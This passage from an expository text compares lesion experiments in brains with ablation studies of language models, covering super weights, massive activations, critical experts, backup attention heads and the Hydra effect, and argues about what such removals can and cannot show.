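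Eye movements are an example of the first possibility. *Methods matter* explains that two areas in the primate brain have their own connections to the circuits that move the eyes. Destroying either area disrupts eye movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting problem. Recovery after the loss of one area therefore doesn't show that its only role was to keep the other working.

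Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, designed a test to separate these explanations. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice trained to detect faint patterns. Destroying V1 in seven mice made them much worse at this, but they partly recovered over the following week. Many neurons had also died in the visual part of the thalamus, which might have caused the lasting impairment.

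They then engineered mice in which light suppresses V1's neurons and tested them in three stages:

1. Silence V1 on a third of trials, chosen so that the mice have normal vision in between.
2. Silence V1 throughout every session for six days, while leaving it active the rest of the time.
3. Go back to silencing it on a third of trials.

All the explanations allow for poor performance in the first stage and recovery in the second, but they differ about the third:

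| Explanation | Predicted result in the third stage |
| --- | --- |
| V1 only supports another area, which has now readjusted | Silencing does little harm |
| The mice have permanently relearned the task with other circuits | Silencing does little harm |
| The mice use V1 when it works and other circuits when it doesn't | Silencing is harmful again |

In 13 mice, silencing the primary visual cortex (V1) on a third of trials severely impaired detection. On the first full day of continuous silencing, the mice's performance had largely recovered. When occasional silencing resumed, the impairment returned within a day. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and that mice use it by default, though other circuits can replace it.

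During the sessions of continuous silencing, the mice performed about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. If a supporting area had readjusted during each session and changed back overnight, they should have done badly at the start of every session. This check could miss a readjustment that took less than about ten minutes, but the mice also showed no significant recovery when they spent half of an earlier session under continuous silencing.

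A change in the mice's strategy could also produce these results. Suppose V1 merely amplifies signals in another area. A mouse might learn to respond to weaker signals while V1 is always silent, but once V1 is silenced only occasionally, it would go back to waiting for strong ones and miss the pattern whenever the light came on. A rise in false alarms during continuous silencing would be a sign of this change in strategy. The three stages make an instructive role more likely, but they don't measure what information V1 carries, which would require changing its activity in specific ways.

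Permanent damage may also set off repairs that silencing does not. Quintana and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but did not recover when researchers silenced it for the same length of time. Silencing is also often incomplete. In Quintana and colleagues' mice, continuous light reduced V1's activity by an average of 76 percent, and the remaining activity may still have affected behavior.

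A behavior can fully recover without its circuit returning to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC in songbirds. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals. But some HVC neurons still fired less than before when the birds were resting.

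### Immediate compensation and its limit

The recoveries described so far took hours or longer. Barrett, Denève and Machens proposed in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (2016) that some circuits compensate almost immediately, without changing any of their connections.

In their theory, a group of neurons jointly represents a signal x, such as the position of an eye. The rest of the brain reads the signal as a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates:

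x̂ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, which cannot be negative, and wᵢ is its weight. The circuit balances excitation against inhibition to keep the squared error (x − x̂)² small while also limiting how much the neurons fire. The signal excites the neurons, and the neurons inhibit one another in proportion to how much of the signal they already represent. If a neuron dies, it no longer inhibits the others, so they fire faster and compensate for its loss.

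For a simple numerical example, suppose there are n identical neurons with a weight of 1, and the cost of firing is β times the sum of the squared rates. The best rate for each neuron is then

r = x/(n + β)

If the signal is 100 and β is 0.1, ten neurons each fire at 9.9 and represent the signal as 99. When five die, the other five each speed up to 19.6, and the represented signal falls only to 98. A single surviving neuron would have to fire at 90.9, and would still represent the signal as 90.9.

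Barrett and colleagues call the point at which compensation fails the recovery boundary. The circuit reaches it when the surviving neurons can no longer produce enough inhibition to balance the excitation. Suppose five neurons with a weight of 1 represent positive signals and five with a weight of −1 represent negative ones. Losing any four neurons has little effect on either kind of signal, but losing all five positive neurons makes every positive signal read as zero, because the negative neurons cannot represent it. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the circuit may reach the boundary after fewer losses.

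If the positive neurons were removed one at a time, losing the first four would have almost no effect, but losing the fifth would severely disrupt the behavior. It would be a mistake to call the fifth neuron the source of the behavior or to say that the first four did nothing, because all five did the same job.

Barrett and colleagues found that the theory could account for changes in the firing of surviving neurons in several systems, including visual cortex. The slow recovery in finches is consistent with the theory, which concerns neurons that share a job and can take over from one another. HVC instead lost excitation from outside, which its own neurons apparently could not replace immediately. Like the neurons in the theory, some language models compensate at once for a missing part, but by other means.

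### Removing parts from systems with known workings

Researchers can test lesion experiments on a system they already understand, such as the simulated microprocessor described earlier. Removing its transistors one at a time wrongly suggested that some were specific to a single game. The simulation avoids many of the problems of animal experiments because its transistors behave predictably, an experimenter can remove each one cleanly, and the others do not adapt. The misleading results therefore came from the logic of the method rather than from poor surgery or recovery.

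Jonas and Kording attribute much of the problem to the choice of behaviors. Playing a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so when a game fails, it is hard to tell which function was lost. They argue that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Neuroscientists have the same problem, because almost any behavior they can test also uses several brain functions. Removing bigger pieces, such as the console's entire graphics chip, might show roughly where different functions are located, but Jonas and Kording consider that only a first step toward understanding how the system works.

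Jonas and Kording (2017) removed only one transistor at a time in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and multiple removals in a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders, in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Its connections stayed fixed throughout, so it could not learn to work around the damage.

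Removing neurons one at a time suggested that two of the input neurons were the most important. Another neuron, whose activity made the player do nothing, seemed not to matter. Among cuts to individual connections, the most damaging was to that neuron's connection to itself. Yet removing the whole neuron, which also removed this connection and ten others, did no harm.

The "do nothing" neuron has an inhibitory connection to itself, which normally limits its response to excitation from one input neuron. Cutting this connection makes the neuron overactive, so the player keeps choosing to do nothing. Also cutting the connection from the input neuron removes the excitation, and the network plays properly again.

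Neuroscientists call it the Sprague effect when a second lesion reverses some or all of the harm from the first. They saw such effects first in cats and later in people. In these cases, the parts needed for the behavior survive the first lesion, but something interferes with them. This is an exception to the earlier rule about minimal cut sets, which assumed that the remaining parts never interfere with one another.

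Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, discuss the neuroscientist Grobstein's conclusion from such cases that lesions can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behavior, but never that it is necessary. If an animal can still do something after an injury, the remaining circuits are adequate. If it can't, they might still be adequate but prevented from working. Seghier and Price agree that this applies when the effects of damage change over time or differ between individuals, but think that necessity can sometimes be established when the effects are stable and consistent. The Mauthner cell is a good candidate for a necessary part of the circuit because fast escapes never returned in the tested fish, though a second lesion that restored them would change that conclusion.

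### Sharing credit among parts

To take account of combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. Imagine adding the parts of a network one by one and recording how much the score changes when a given part is added. The part's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order. If there are only two parts, A and B, the value of A is

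φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

where v is the score with only the listed parts in place, and ∅ means that neither is. The first bracket covers the order in which A comes first, and the second covers the order in which B does.

In one made-up system, A and B are backups for each other. In another, A excites a "do nothing" neuron and B inhibits it.

| Parts in place | Score with two backups | Score with excitation and brake |
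| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 100 |
| A only | 100 | 0 |
| B only | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Removing either backup from the intact system does not lower the score, so both would seem unimportant if they were only removed one at a time. Each has a Shapley value of 50, because it raises the score by 100 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. The two values add up to the whole score.

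In the second system, removing only the brake lowers the score by 100 points, and removing only the excitation doesn't change it. The brake has a Shapley value of 50, and the excitation has a value of −50 because adding it to a system with no brake lowers the score by 100. The values add up to 0 because the system does equally well with both parts or with neither.

Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern in their network. The brake had a high positive Shapley value, and the connection that excited the "do nothing" neuron had a large negative one, even though cutting that connection alone had made little difference. The "do nothing" neuron moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

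Calculating exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical. Nineteen neurons can be present or absent in 524,288 combinations, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the neurons. The resulting values did not explain how the network worked. To work that out, the researchers measured how strongly pairs of connections interacted and examined the neurons' activity during the game.

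They also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Removals that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the size of the change had no clear relation to the Shapley values. The agreement between the two measurements doesn't confirm the ranking from single removals, because both rely on the same removals and can miss what happens when several parts are gone.

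The Shapley value averages over many damaged versions of a system, so it doesn't measure a part's effect in the intact system alone. In the made-up example, the excitation's value of −50 comes entirely from the system with no brake. The excitation does no harm in the intact system, where the brake is present. A part with a negative Shapley value may therefore be harmless in normal operation, and the intact system may still work after losing a part with a high one.

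## Language models ruined by the loss of one weight

Some language models have a single weight, among billions, whose loss turns their output into gibberish. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call it a super weight. They measured the damage with standard tests, mostly multiple choice, and with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. If the model gives the actual tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, its perplexity is

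exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)/T)

A model that gave each token that actually came next a probability of 1/6 would have a perplexity of 6. A model that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. Perplexity has no upper limit, because a model can put nearly all its probability on the wrong token.

The table gives the results for Llama-7B, an early Meta model with nearly seven billion weights.

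| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero, but its main effect restored | 721 | 50.1% |

The summary of the work overstates the Llama-7B result when it mentions a thousandfold rise in perplexity and accuracy no better than guessing. Perplexity rose 214-fold, and some scores stayed above chance. The damaged model scored 39.6 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that usually have four choices. But when it had to supply the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 73.5 percent to 0.5 percent.

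### How to find a super weight

Each feed-forward layer in Llama-7B expands a token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, then shrinks it back to 4,096 and adds the result to the residual stream. The matrix that does the shrinking is the down projection, and all the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in down projections, usually in early layers. Each output of this matrix is a weighted sum of its inputs:

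yⱼ = Wⱼ₁x₁ + Wⱼ₂x₂ + … + Wⱼₙxₙ

If one input xₖ and its weight Wⱼₖ are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum. To find a super weight, Yu and colleagues run the model on one prompt and look for a layer where the down projection has both a huge input and a huge output. The positions of these two numbers identify the weight. They set it to zero and repeat the search until the huge outputs are mostly gone. Most models had three or fewer super weights, and one had six.

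Specifying one weight out of seven billion takes about 33 bits, yet this method needs only one run of the model for each weight it finds.

### A constant that later layers need

A super weight produces a huge activation in the residual stream that persists through most of the later layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described such activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In Llama-2-7B, the largest is about 2,500, while a typical activation is about 0.2. They appear on the first token and on the first period or line break, and their values hardly depend on the text.

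Sun, Chen and colleagues set these activations, at most four of them, to zero in one layer of Llama-2-7B. Perplexity became infinite and average accuracy fell from 69.0 to 36.8 percent. When they set the activations to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.9 percent. The model therefore needs these activations to work, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

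Later layers need the constant partly because the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward layer. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector has two huge entries, about 2,557 and −1,507, which give it a length of nearly 3,000. The other 4,094 entries together account for less than 1 percent of that length, so the rescaled vector is almost the same for any text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an extra set of fixed parameters.

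Attention heads use this fixed vector. A head has to divide 100 percent of its attention among the tokens it can see, even if none of them is relevant. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), what a head copies from the sink is nearly identical for every later token, so it acts as a constant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B, removing what one early feed-forward layer adds to the first token eliminated the huge activation, and no attention sinks formed in any layer.

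Setting the huge entries to zero also makes the rescaling step magnify the small entries more than a hundredfold, so later layers receive a first token unlike any in training. Some of the collapse is probably what Li and Janson call spoofing, where the replacement value itself does harm.

The huge activation explains only part of what a super weight does. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the activation, they recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the reported scores after restoration equal the intact model's to the second decimal place, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity of 721. On the other five tests, the recovery was 31 percent. Measured by average log probability, restoring the activation recovered only about a tenth of what was lost.

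The rest of the damage presumably comes from other tokens, since the same weight acts on every token. Without this weight, Llama-7B gives too much probability to very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9 percent.

### The same weakness in a much larger model

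*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) zeroed five rows in each of the two matrices that expand the vector in one early feed-forward layer, just before the down projection. These were the rows that produced the largest values. In Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, average accuracy on five tests fell from 81.3 to 38.1 percent.

In the reverse experiment, Oh and colleagues kept those five rows and zeroed the rest of the two matrices. This removed thousands of times as many weights, but accuracy fell only to 76.4 percent. They infer that training concentrates on the few important rows. A simpler explanation is that the constant is the most important thing this layer produces, and a few rows are enough to produce it. All the other layers were intact, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's knowledge of language is in those rows.

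### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed known super weights in five models.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
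| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity became drastically worse in all five models, but whether OLMo-7B was ruined depends on the measure. It kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on ARC-Easy, so it was only somewhat worse at answering science questions.

The two measures can disagree because a multiple-choice test depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. If the damage makes all four answers a thousand times less probable, their ranking stays the same and accuracy doesn't change, but the perplexity of the right answer rises sharply. OLMo-7B evidently retained much of its information about science after it lost the ability to predict ordinary text.

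Subramanian and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in accuracy to OLMo-7B's size. But Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large, and both fell to chance accuracy. Another possible reason is that the replication zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B.

### Five models with no super weights found

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they could find in five other models, with no measurable effect, and they conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. However, Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, since removing 7,000 very large weights barely hurt Llama-7B. Failing to find a critical weight doesn't establish that a model has none.

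At least two of the five do have one. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) zeroed the huge activations in many models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Perplexity rose from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B, and Llama-3.2-1B collapsed in the same way.

Other models do seem to depend less on these activations. The same treatment raised the perplexity of Gemma-2-9B, a close relative of another of the five, only from 6.38 to 7.09, and that of Gemma-3-12B from 5.49 to 5.52. OLMo-2-7B, a successor to the fragile OLMo-7B, had no activations large enough to count. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse.

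Some newer models break after losing a few thousand weights, if the experimenter chooses them well. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight θ by

−θ × ∂ℓ/∂θ

where ℓ is the model's error and ∂ℓ/∂θ is its gradient. This estimates how much the error would rise if the weight were zero. Zeroing about 1,500 high-scoring weights in Llama-3.2-3B, or one in two million, brought its scores on most tests close to zero. Choosing the same number by size alone or by gradient alone did far less damage.

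Zeroing the weights with the lowest scores also ruined the models, although the formula predicts that removing them should help. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and zeroing a large weight is a large change. Most of the chosen weights were in the models' last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones, so they may be a different kind of weak point.

### Training only the important weights

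Training only a model's most important weights can make it worse at the task being taught. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of the most important weights in OLMo-1B on questions similar to those in ARC-Easy and froze everything else. The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same down projections, accuracy rose from 60.7 to 64.2 percent.

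The result fits the comparison with a fuse, because a part that everything needs can be a bad one to adjust. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the random control was a single run on one model and every experiment used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for such sensitive weights. Yu and colleagues also list only two super weights in OLMo-1B, so almost none of the trained weights can have been super weights.

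### Neurons that fail only as a group

Some models withstand the loss of any one important neuron but collapse when they lose several together. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for such groups. They added noise to the input 100 times, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order, starting with the most changed, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They counted any single output of a layer's matrices as a neuron, and most of those they found were outputs of down projections.

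The groups ranged from three to 45 neurons. Silencing three neurons in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, so the model must have been extremely confident in wrong tokens.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the group had four members, and Qin and colleagues tested every combination of them:

| Neurons silenced | Highest perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.7 |
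| Any three | 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The four neurons are a minimal cut set, since removing only three of them does not cause the collapse. An experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would have found nothing important here. The pattern resembles the spare lookups described earlier and the recovery boundary in Barrett and colleagues' theory of neuron loss, though Qin and colleagues did not establish what the four neurons have in common.

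Silencing the critical neurons in three models of about 70 billion weights each brought their scores to exactly zero on all seven tests. One of these tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, where guessing would score about 25 percent. A score of zero therefore suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers, but it doesn't show that they had lost all their knowledge of science.

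### Critical experts

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of experts produce the huge activations in these models. Removing those experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B weakened its attention sinks by about 90 percent.

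Three of that model's 6,144 experts are critical. Each expert has nearly five million weights, so removing three of them is a much larger change than removing a single super weight. But removing three random experts had almost no effect, even when they came from the same layers.

Removing the three experts hurt performance on some tests much more than on others. In the model's ordinary mode, accuracy fell from 79.5 to 76.1 percent on ARC-Easy and from 89.6 to 42.4 percent on school mathematics problems. In the mode where the model reasons at length before answering, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 80 percent to zero.

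DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern from OLMo-7B. Removing ten experts raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8 percent. When researchers measure perplexity, the model predicts each token of an existing text, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. To solve a mathematics problem, it must build on thousands of its own tokens, so errors can accumulate. Su, Li and colleagues saw damaged models repeat themselves on nearly every problem until they reached the length limit.

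### An earlier link between fragility and memorization

Before researchers studied super weights, there was some evidence that fragile networks have learned less. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained image classifiers on data in which some or all of the labels were random. A network can learn random labels only by memorizing them. When the researchers silenced units in random order, the memorizing networks lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels.

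The link also held among networks trained only on true labels. Across 192 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those that better withstood the loss of units tended to be more accurate on new images, with a correlation of 0.91.

This evidence supports inferring shallowness from fragility in a limited sense, where "shallow" means that a network has memorized examples rather than learned general patterns. But it concerns the average effect of random removals, whereas a search for the single most damaging weight measures the worst case. Language models with super weights easily pass a random-removal test, because removing random parts of similar size does almost nothing.

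Even the average-case link can fail. Morcos and colleagues point out that a memorizing network could withstand the removal of units by storing copies of the same information. They trained some networks with dropout, which silences random units during training. Those that memorized random labels tolerated removals up to about the fraction of units silenced in training. Beyond that, they failed much faster than networks trained on true labels.

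Morcos and colleagues also found that units responding mainly to one class of image were no more important than others, and in the CIFAR-10 networks they tended to be less important. How selectively a unit responded was therefore a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

### Could a whole command of language be shallow?

Stopping a behavior by changing one weight does not prove the behavior shallow. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B wrecks its ability to predict text and makes its answers to science questions no better than guesses. If that proved shallowness, the model's grammar, factual knowledge and ability to follow a passage would all be shallow, along with practically everything else it does with language.

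Concluding from this that language models are shallow throughout would make the test useless for its usual purpose of distinguishing a model's shallow behaviors from its other ones. Memorized phrases and elaborate reasoning would both fail it, much as a single missing transistor could stop all three games on Jonas and Kording's chip.

The test would also lead to the bizarre conclusion that Gemma-3-1B has a deeper command of language than Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger and stronger model. Llama-3.1-405B collapses when a few rows of one layer are missing, while zeroing the huge activations in Gemma-3-1B raises its perplexity only from 9.79 to 10.21. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments removed slightly different things.

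Language models also don't seem to need these activations to perform well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with a different arrangement of the rescaling steps, which suppressed the huge activations without making the models worse at predicting text. Those models may have other weak points. Still, if two models can be equally good at language when only one relies on a huge constant, that reliance comes from how engineers built the model and is weak evidence about how deep its abilities are.

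Defenders of the inference can reasonably reply that a general collapse disables everything at once, and that they meant only selective breaks, where a small change stops one behavior and spares the rest. The super weight is not a counterexample to this narrower claim, and a selective break establishes more than a general one, as with the arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

Whether a break looks selective depends on which tests the experimenter runs. Without three of its experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores almost the same on ARC-Easy but zero on competition mathematics. Those experts support attention sinks throughout the model, and the competition problems probably suffered most because they require long chains of reasoning, in which small errors add up. An experimenter who ran only these two tests might wrongly conclude that the three experts contain the model's mathematical ability, and that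 this ability is a shallow addition. To show that the experts do something specific to mathematics, the experimenter would need to compare tasks of similar length and difficulty, and to replace the experts' output with its average to check whether mathematics depends on anything from them besides a constant.

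## Language models that compensate for removed parts

Removing a component often has little effect on what a language model does. The component may still have been important, with later parts of the model making up for its loss. Concluding that it was unimportant is therefore as risky as concluding that a behavior was shallow because a small intervention broke it.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Voita and colleagues removed most of the attention heads from a translation model with little loss of performance. This and other early experiments suggested that many heads do very little, but the removed heads may still have contributed to the intact model's performance, and removing a different selection of the same size might have severely reduced it.

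### A sentence with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a clear case of compensation in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

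One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out the one that appears twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced a procedure like this to 26 heads, which work in three main stages:

1. Some heads detect that a name, here "John", has appeared before.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, steer later heads' attention away from the repeated name.
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

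Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5 percent. When they measured again which heads contributed to the answer, they found that others had taken over, and they named the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers in the intact model. Two others attended equally to both names, and one attended more to the wrong name.

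In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from removing different combinations of parts. They used zero ablation and a single sentence pattern, on which the intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed separately | Loss when removed together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
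| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name movers or the backups does little harm while the other group is intact. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. This resembles overdetermination, where either of two bullets is enough to kill, except that the backups contribute much less while the name movers are present.

Even removing all eleven of these heads did not reliably stop the behavior. The average margin was still 1.27, and the model got 71 percent of the prompts right.

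The behavior easily withstands the loss of its three main heads, but the backups gave little protection against misleading text. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. Repeating the wrong name instead had almost no effect.

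### Direct and total effects

The importance of a name mover depends on whether later parts of the model can change in response to its removal. A component's direct effect is its own contribution to the output, with every other component held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the output when the component is removed and all later components respond.

Suppose a margin of 3 consists of 2 from head A, 0.5 from head B, and 0.5 from everything else. When A is removed, B's contribution rises to 2.

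| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | A removed, the rest held fixed | A removed, the rest free to respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total margin | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The direct effect of A is 3 − 1 = 2, and its total effect is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The difference of 1.5 is self-repair, which here offsets three quarters of the direct effect.

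An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. Researchers can calculate its direct effect without removing anything, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. If they hold the final rescaling step at its value in the intact model, they can easily calculate each component's share of a logit from its output.

Gong and colleagues measured how far the two effects can differ in a real model. They added up each group of heads' direct contributions to the margin before and after removing the name movers.

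| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Actual margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. The name movers' direct effect was 2.52, almost the whole margin, but their total effect was only 0.28.

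The eight backups increased their contribution by 1.11, and the other 133 heads together increased theirs by 1.17, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably came from the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues found that after they removed the name movers, these two heads counted less against the right name, and one began to count in its favor.

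A component's total effect can also be much larger than its direct effect. The S-inhibition heads contribute little to the output directly and work mainly through their effect on the name movers. In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31, more than four times as much as removing the name movers did. An experimenter who ranked heads only by the damage from removing them would badly underestimate the name movers, which write the answer.

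### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a larger language model, with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 small developed backups because of dropout, which silences random units during training. The larger model was trained without any dropout.

They tested it on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at the last token with the same layer's output on other prompts, and averaged the results over 15 such replacements. They measured the logit of the model's original top choice relative to the average logit of all tokens.

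McGrath and colleagues had expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts, they found the opposite. They traced this to two kinds of response:

- **Another attention layer contributed more.** After they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.
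- **Late feed-forward layers suppressed the answer less.** In the intact model, these layers often lowered the score of the leading token. When an attention layer that promoted the token was missing, they lowered it less.

At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. For example, removing a layer that directly contributed 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Compensation was usually incomplete, so ablations still gave some information about which layers mattered.

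The compensation was also very predictable at some depths. At layer 23, a straight-line relationship between the removed contribution and the later layers' response explained 92 percent of the variance. This figure measures how regular the response was, not how much of the removed contribution it restored. If later layers always restored a tenth of the removed contribution, the line would explain 100 percent of the variance.

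At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers suppressing the answer less, not from a spare attention layer taking over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is a weakening of opposition that was already there.

Compensation was much less regular at both ends of the model. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, so later layers had little direct contribution to replace. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

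McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple mechanisms that would make a component's total effect exactly zero. Suppose a component adds 2 to a score. In the first mechanism, which they call erasure, a later component always subtracts whatever the first one added, so removing the first one doesn't change the score. In self-repair, the later component normally adds nothing, but adds 2 if the first one is missing. The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0 in both cases, but only in self-repair did the removed component contribute to the final score. An experimenter has to observe what the later component does before and after the removal to tell the two apart.

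The experiment is good evidence that compensation doesn't require dropout and isn't limited to one small model or one task. But McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so they could not identify individual backup heads. They also measured the score of one token rather than how often the answer changed, and a 30 percent net loss could change an answer that had only a narrow margin.

### Searching for backups

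Wang and colleagues discovered the backups because they already suspected that several heads did the same job, and removed all the known ones together. Gong and colleagues developed a more systematic method, which they call conditional co-ablation. It starts with a set of heads that researchers already think are important, called the primary set:

1. Remove each of the other heads in turn from the intact model, and measure how much the output changes.
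2. Remove the whole primary set.
3. With the primary set still missing, remove each of the other heads in turn and measure the change again.
4. Score each head by how much its effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

Even an important head scores zero if removing it has the same effect in both situations. A backup scores highly because removing it has a much larger effect once the primary set is gone. Scoring the 141 heads on the indirect-object task takes 283 runs of the model per prompt, in addition to the intact run.

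The method doesn't need to know the right answer, because it measures the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. Let pᵢ be the intact model's probability for token i, and vᵢ the amount by which removing the head lowers that token's logit. The size of the effect is

E = p₁(v₁ − v̄)² + p₂(v₂ − v̄)² + … + pₙ(vₙ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of the vᵢ, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of one half each. If removing a head lowers only Mary's logit by 2, then v̄ is 1 and E is 1. If it lowers both logits by 2, E is 0, which is correct because the probabilities stay the same.

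Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of individual heads in the intact model can completely miss a backup. The idea of the proof is to construct a model in which a backup and an irrelevant head look identical. In a simplified version, the margin is

3 × [q + (1 − q)b]

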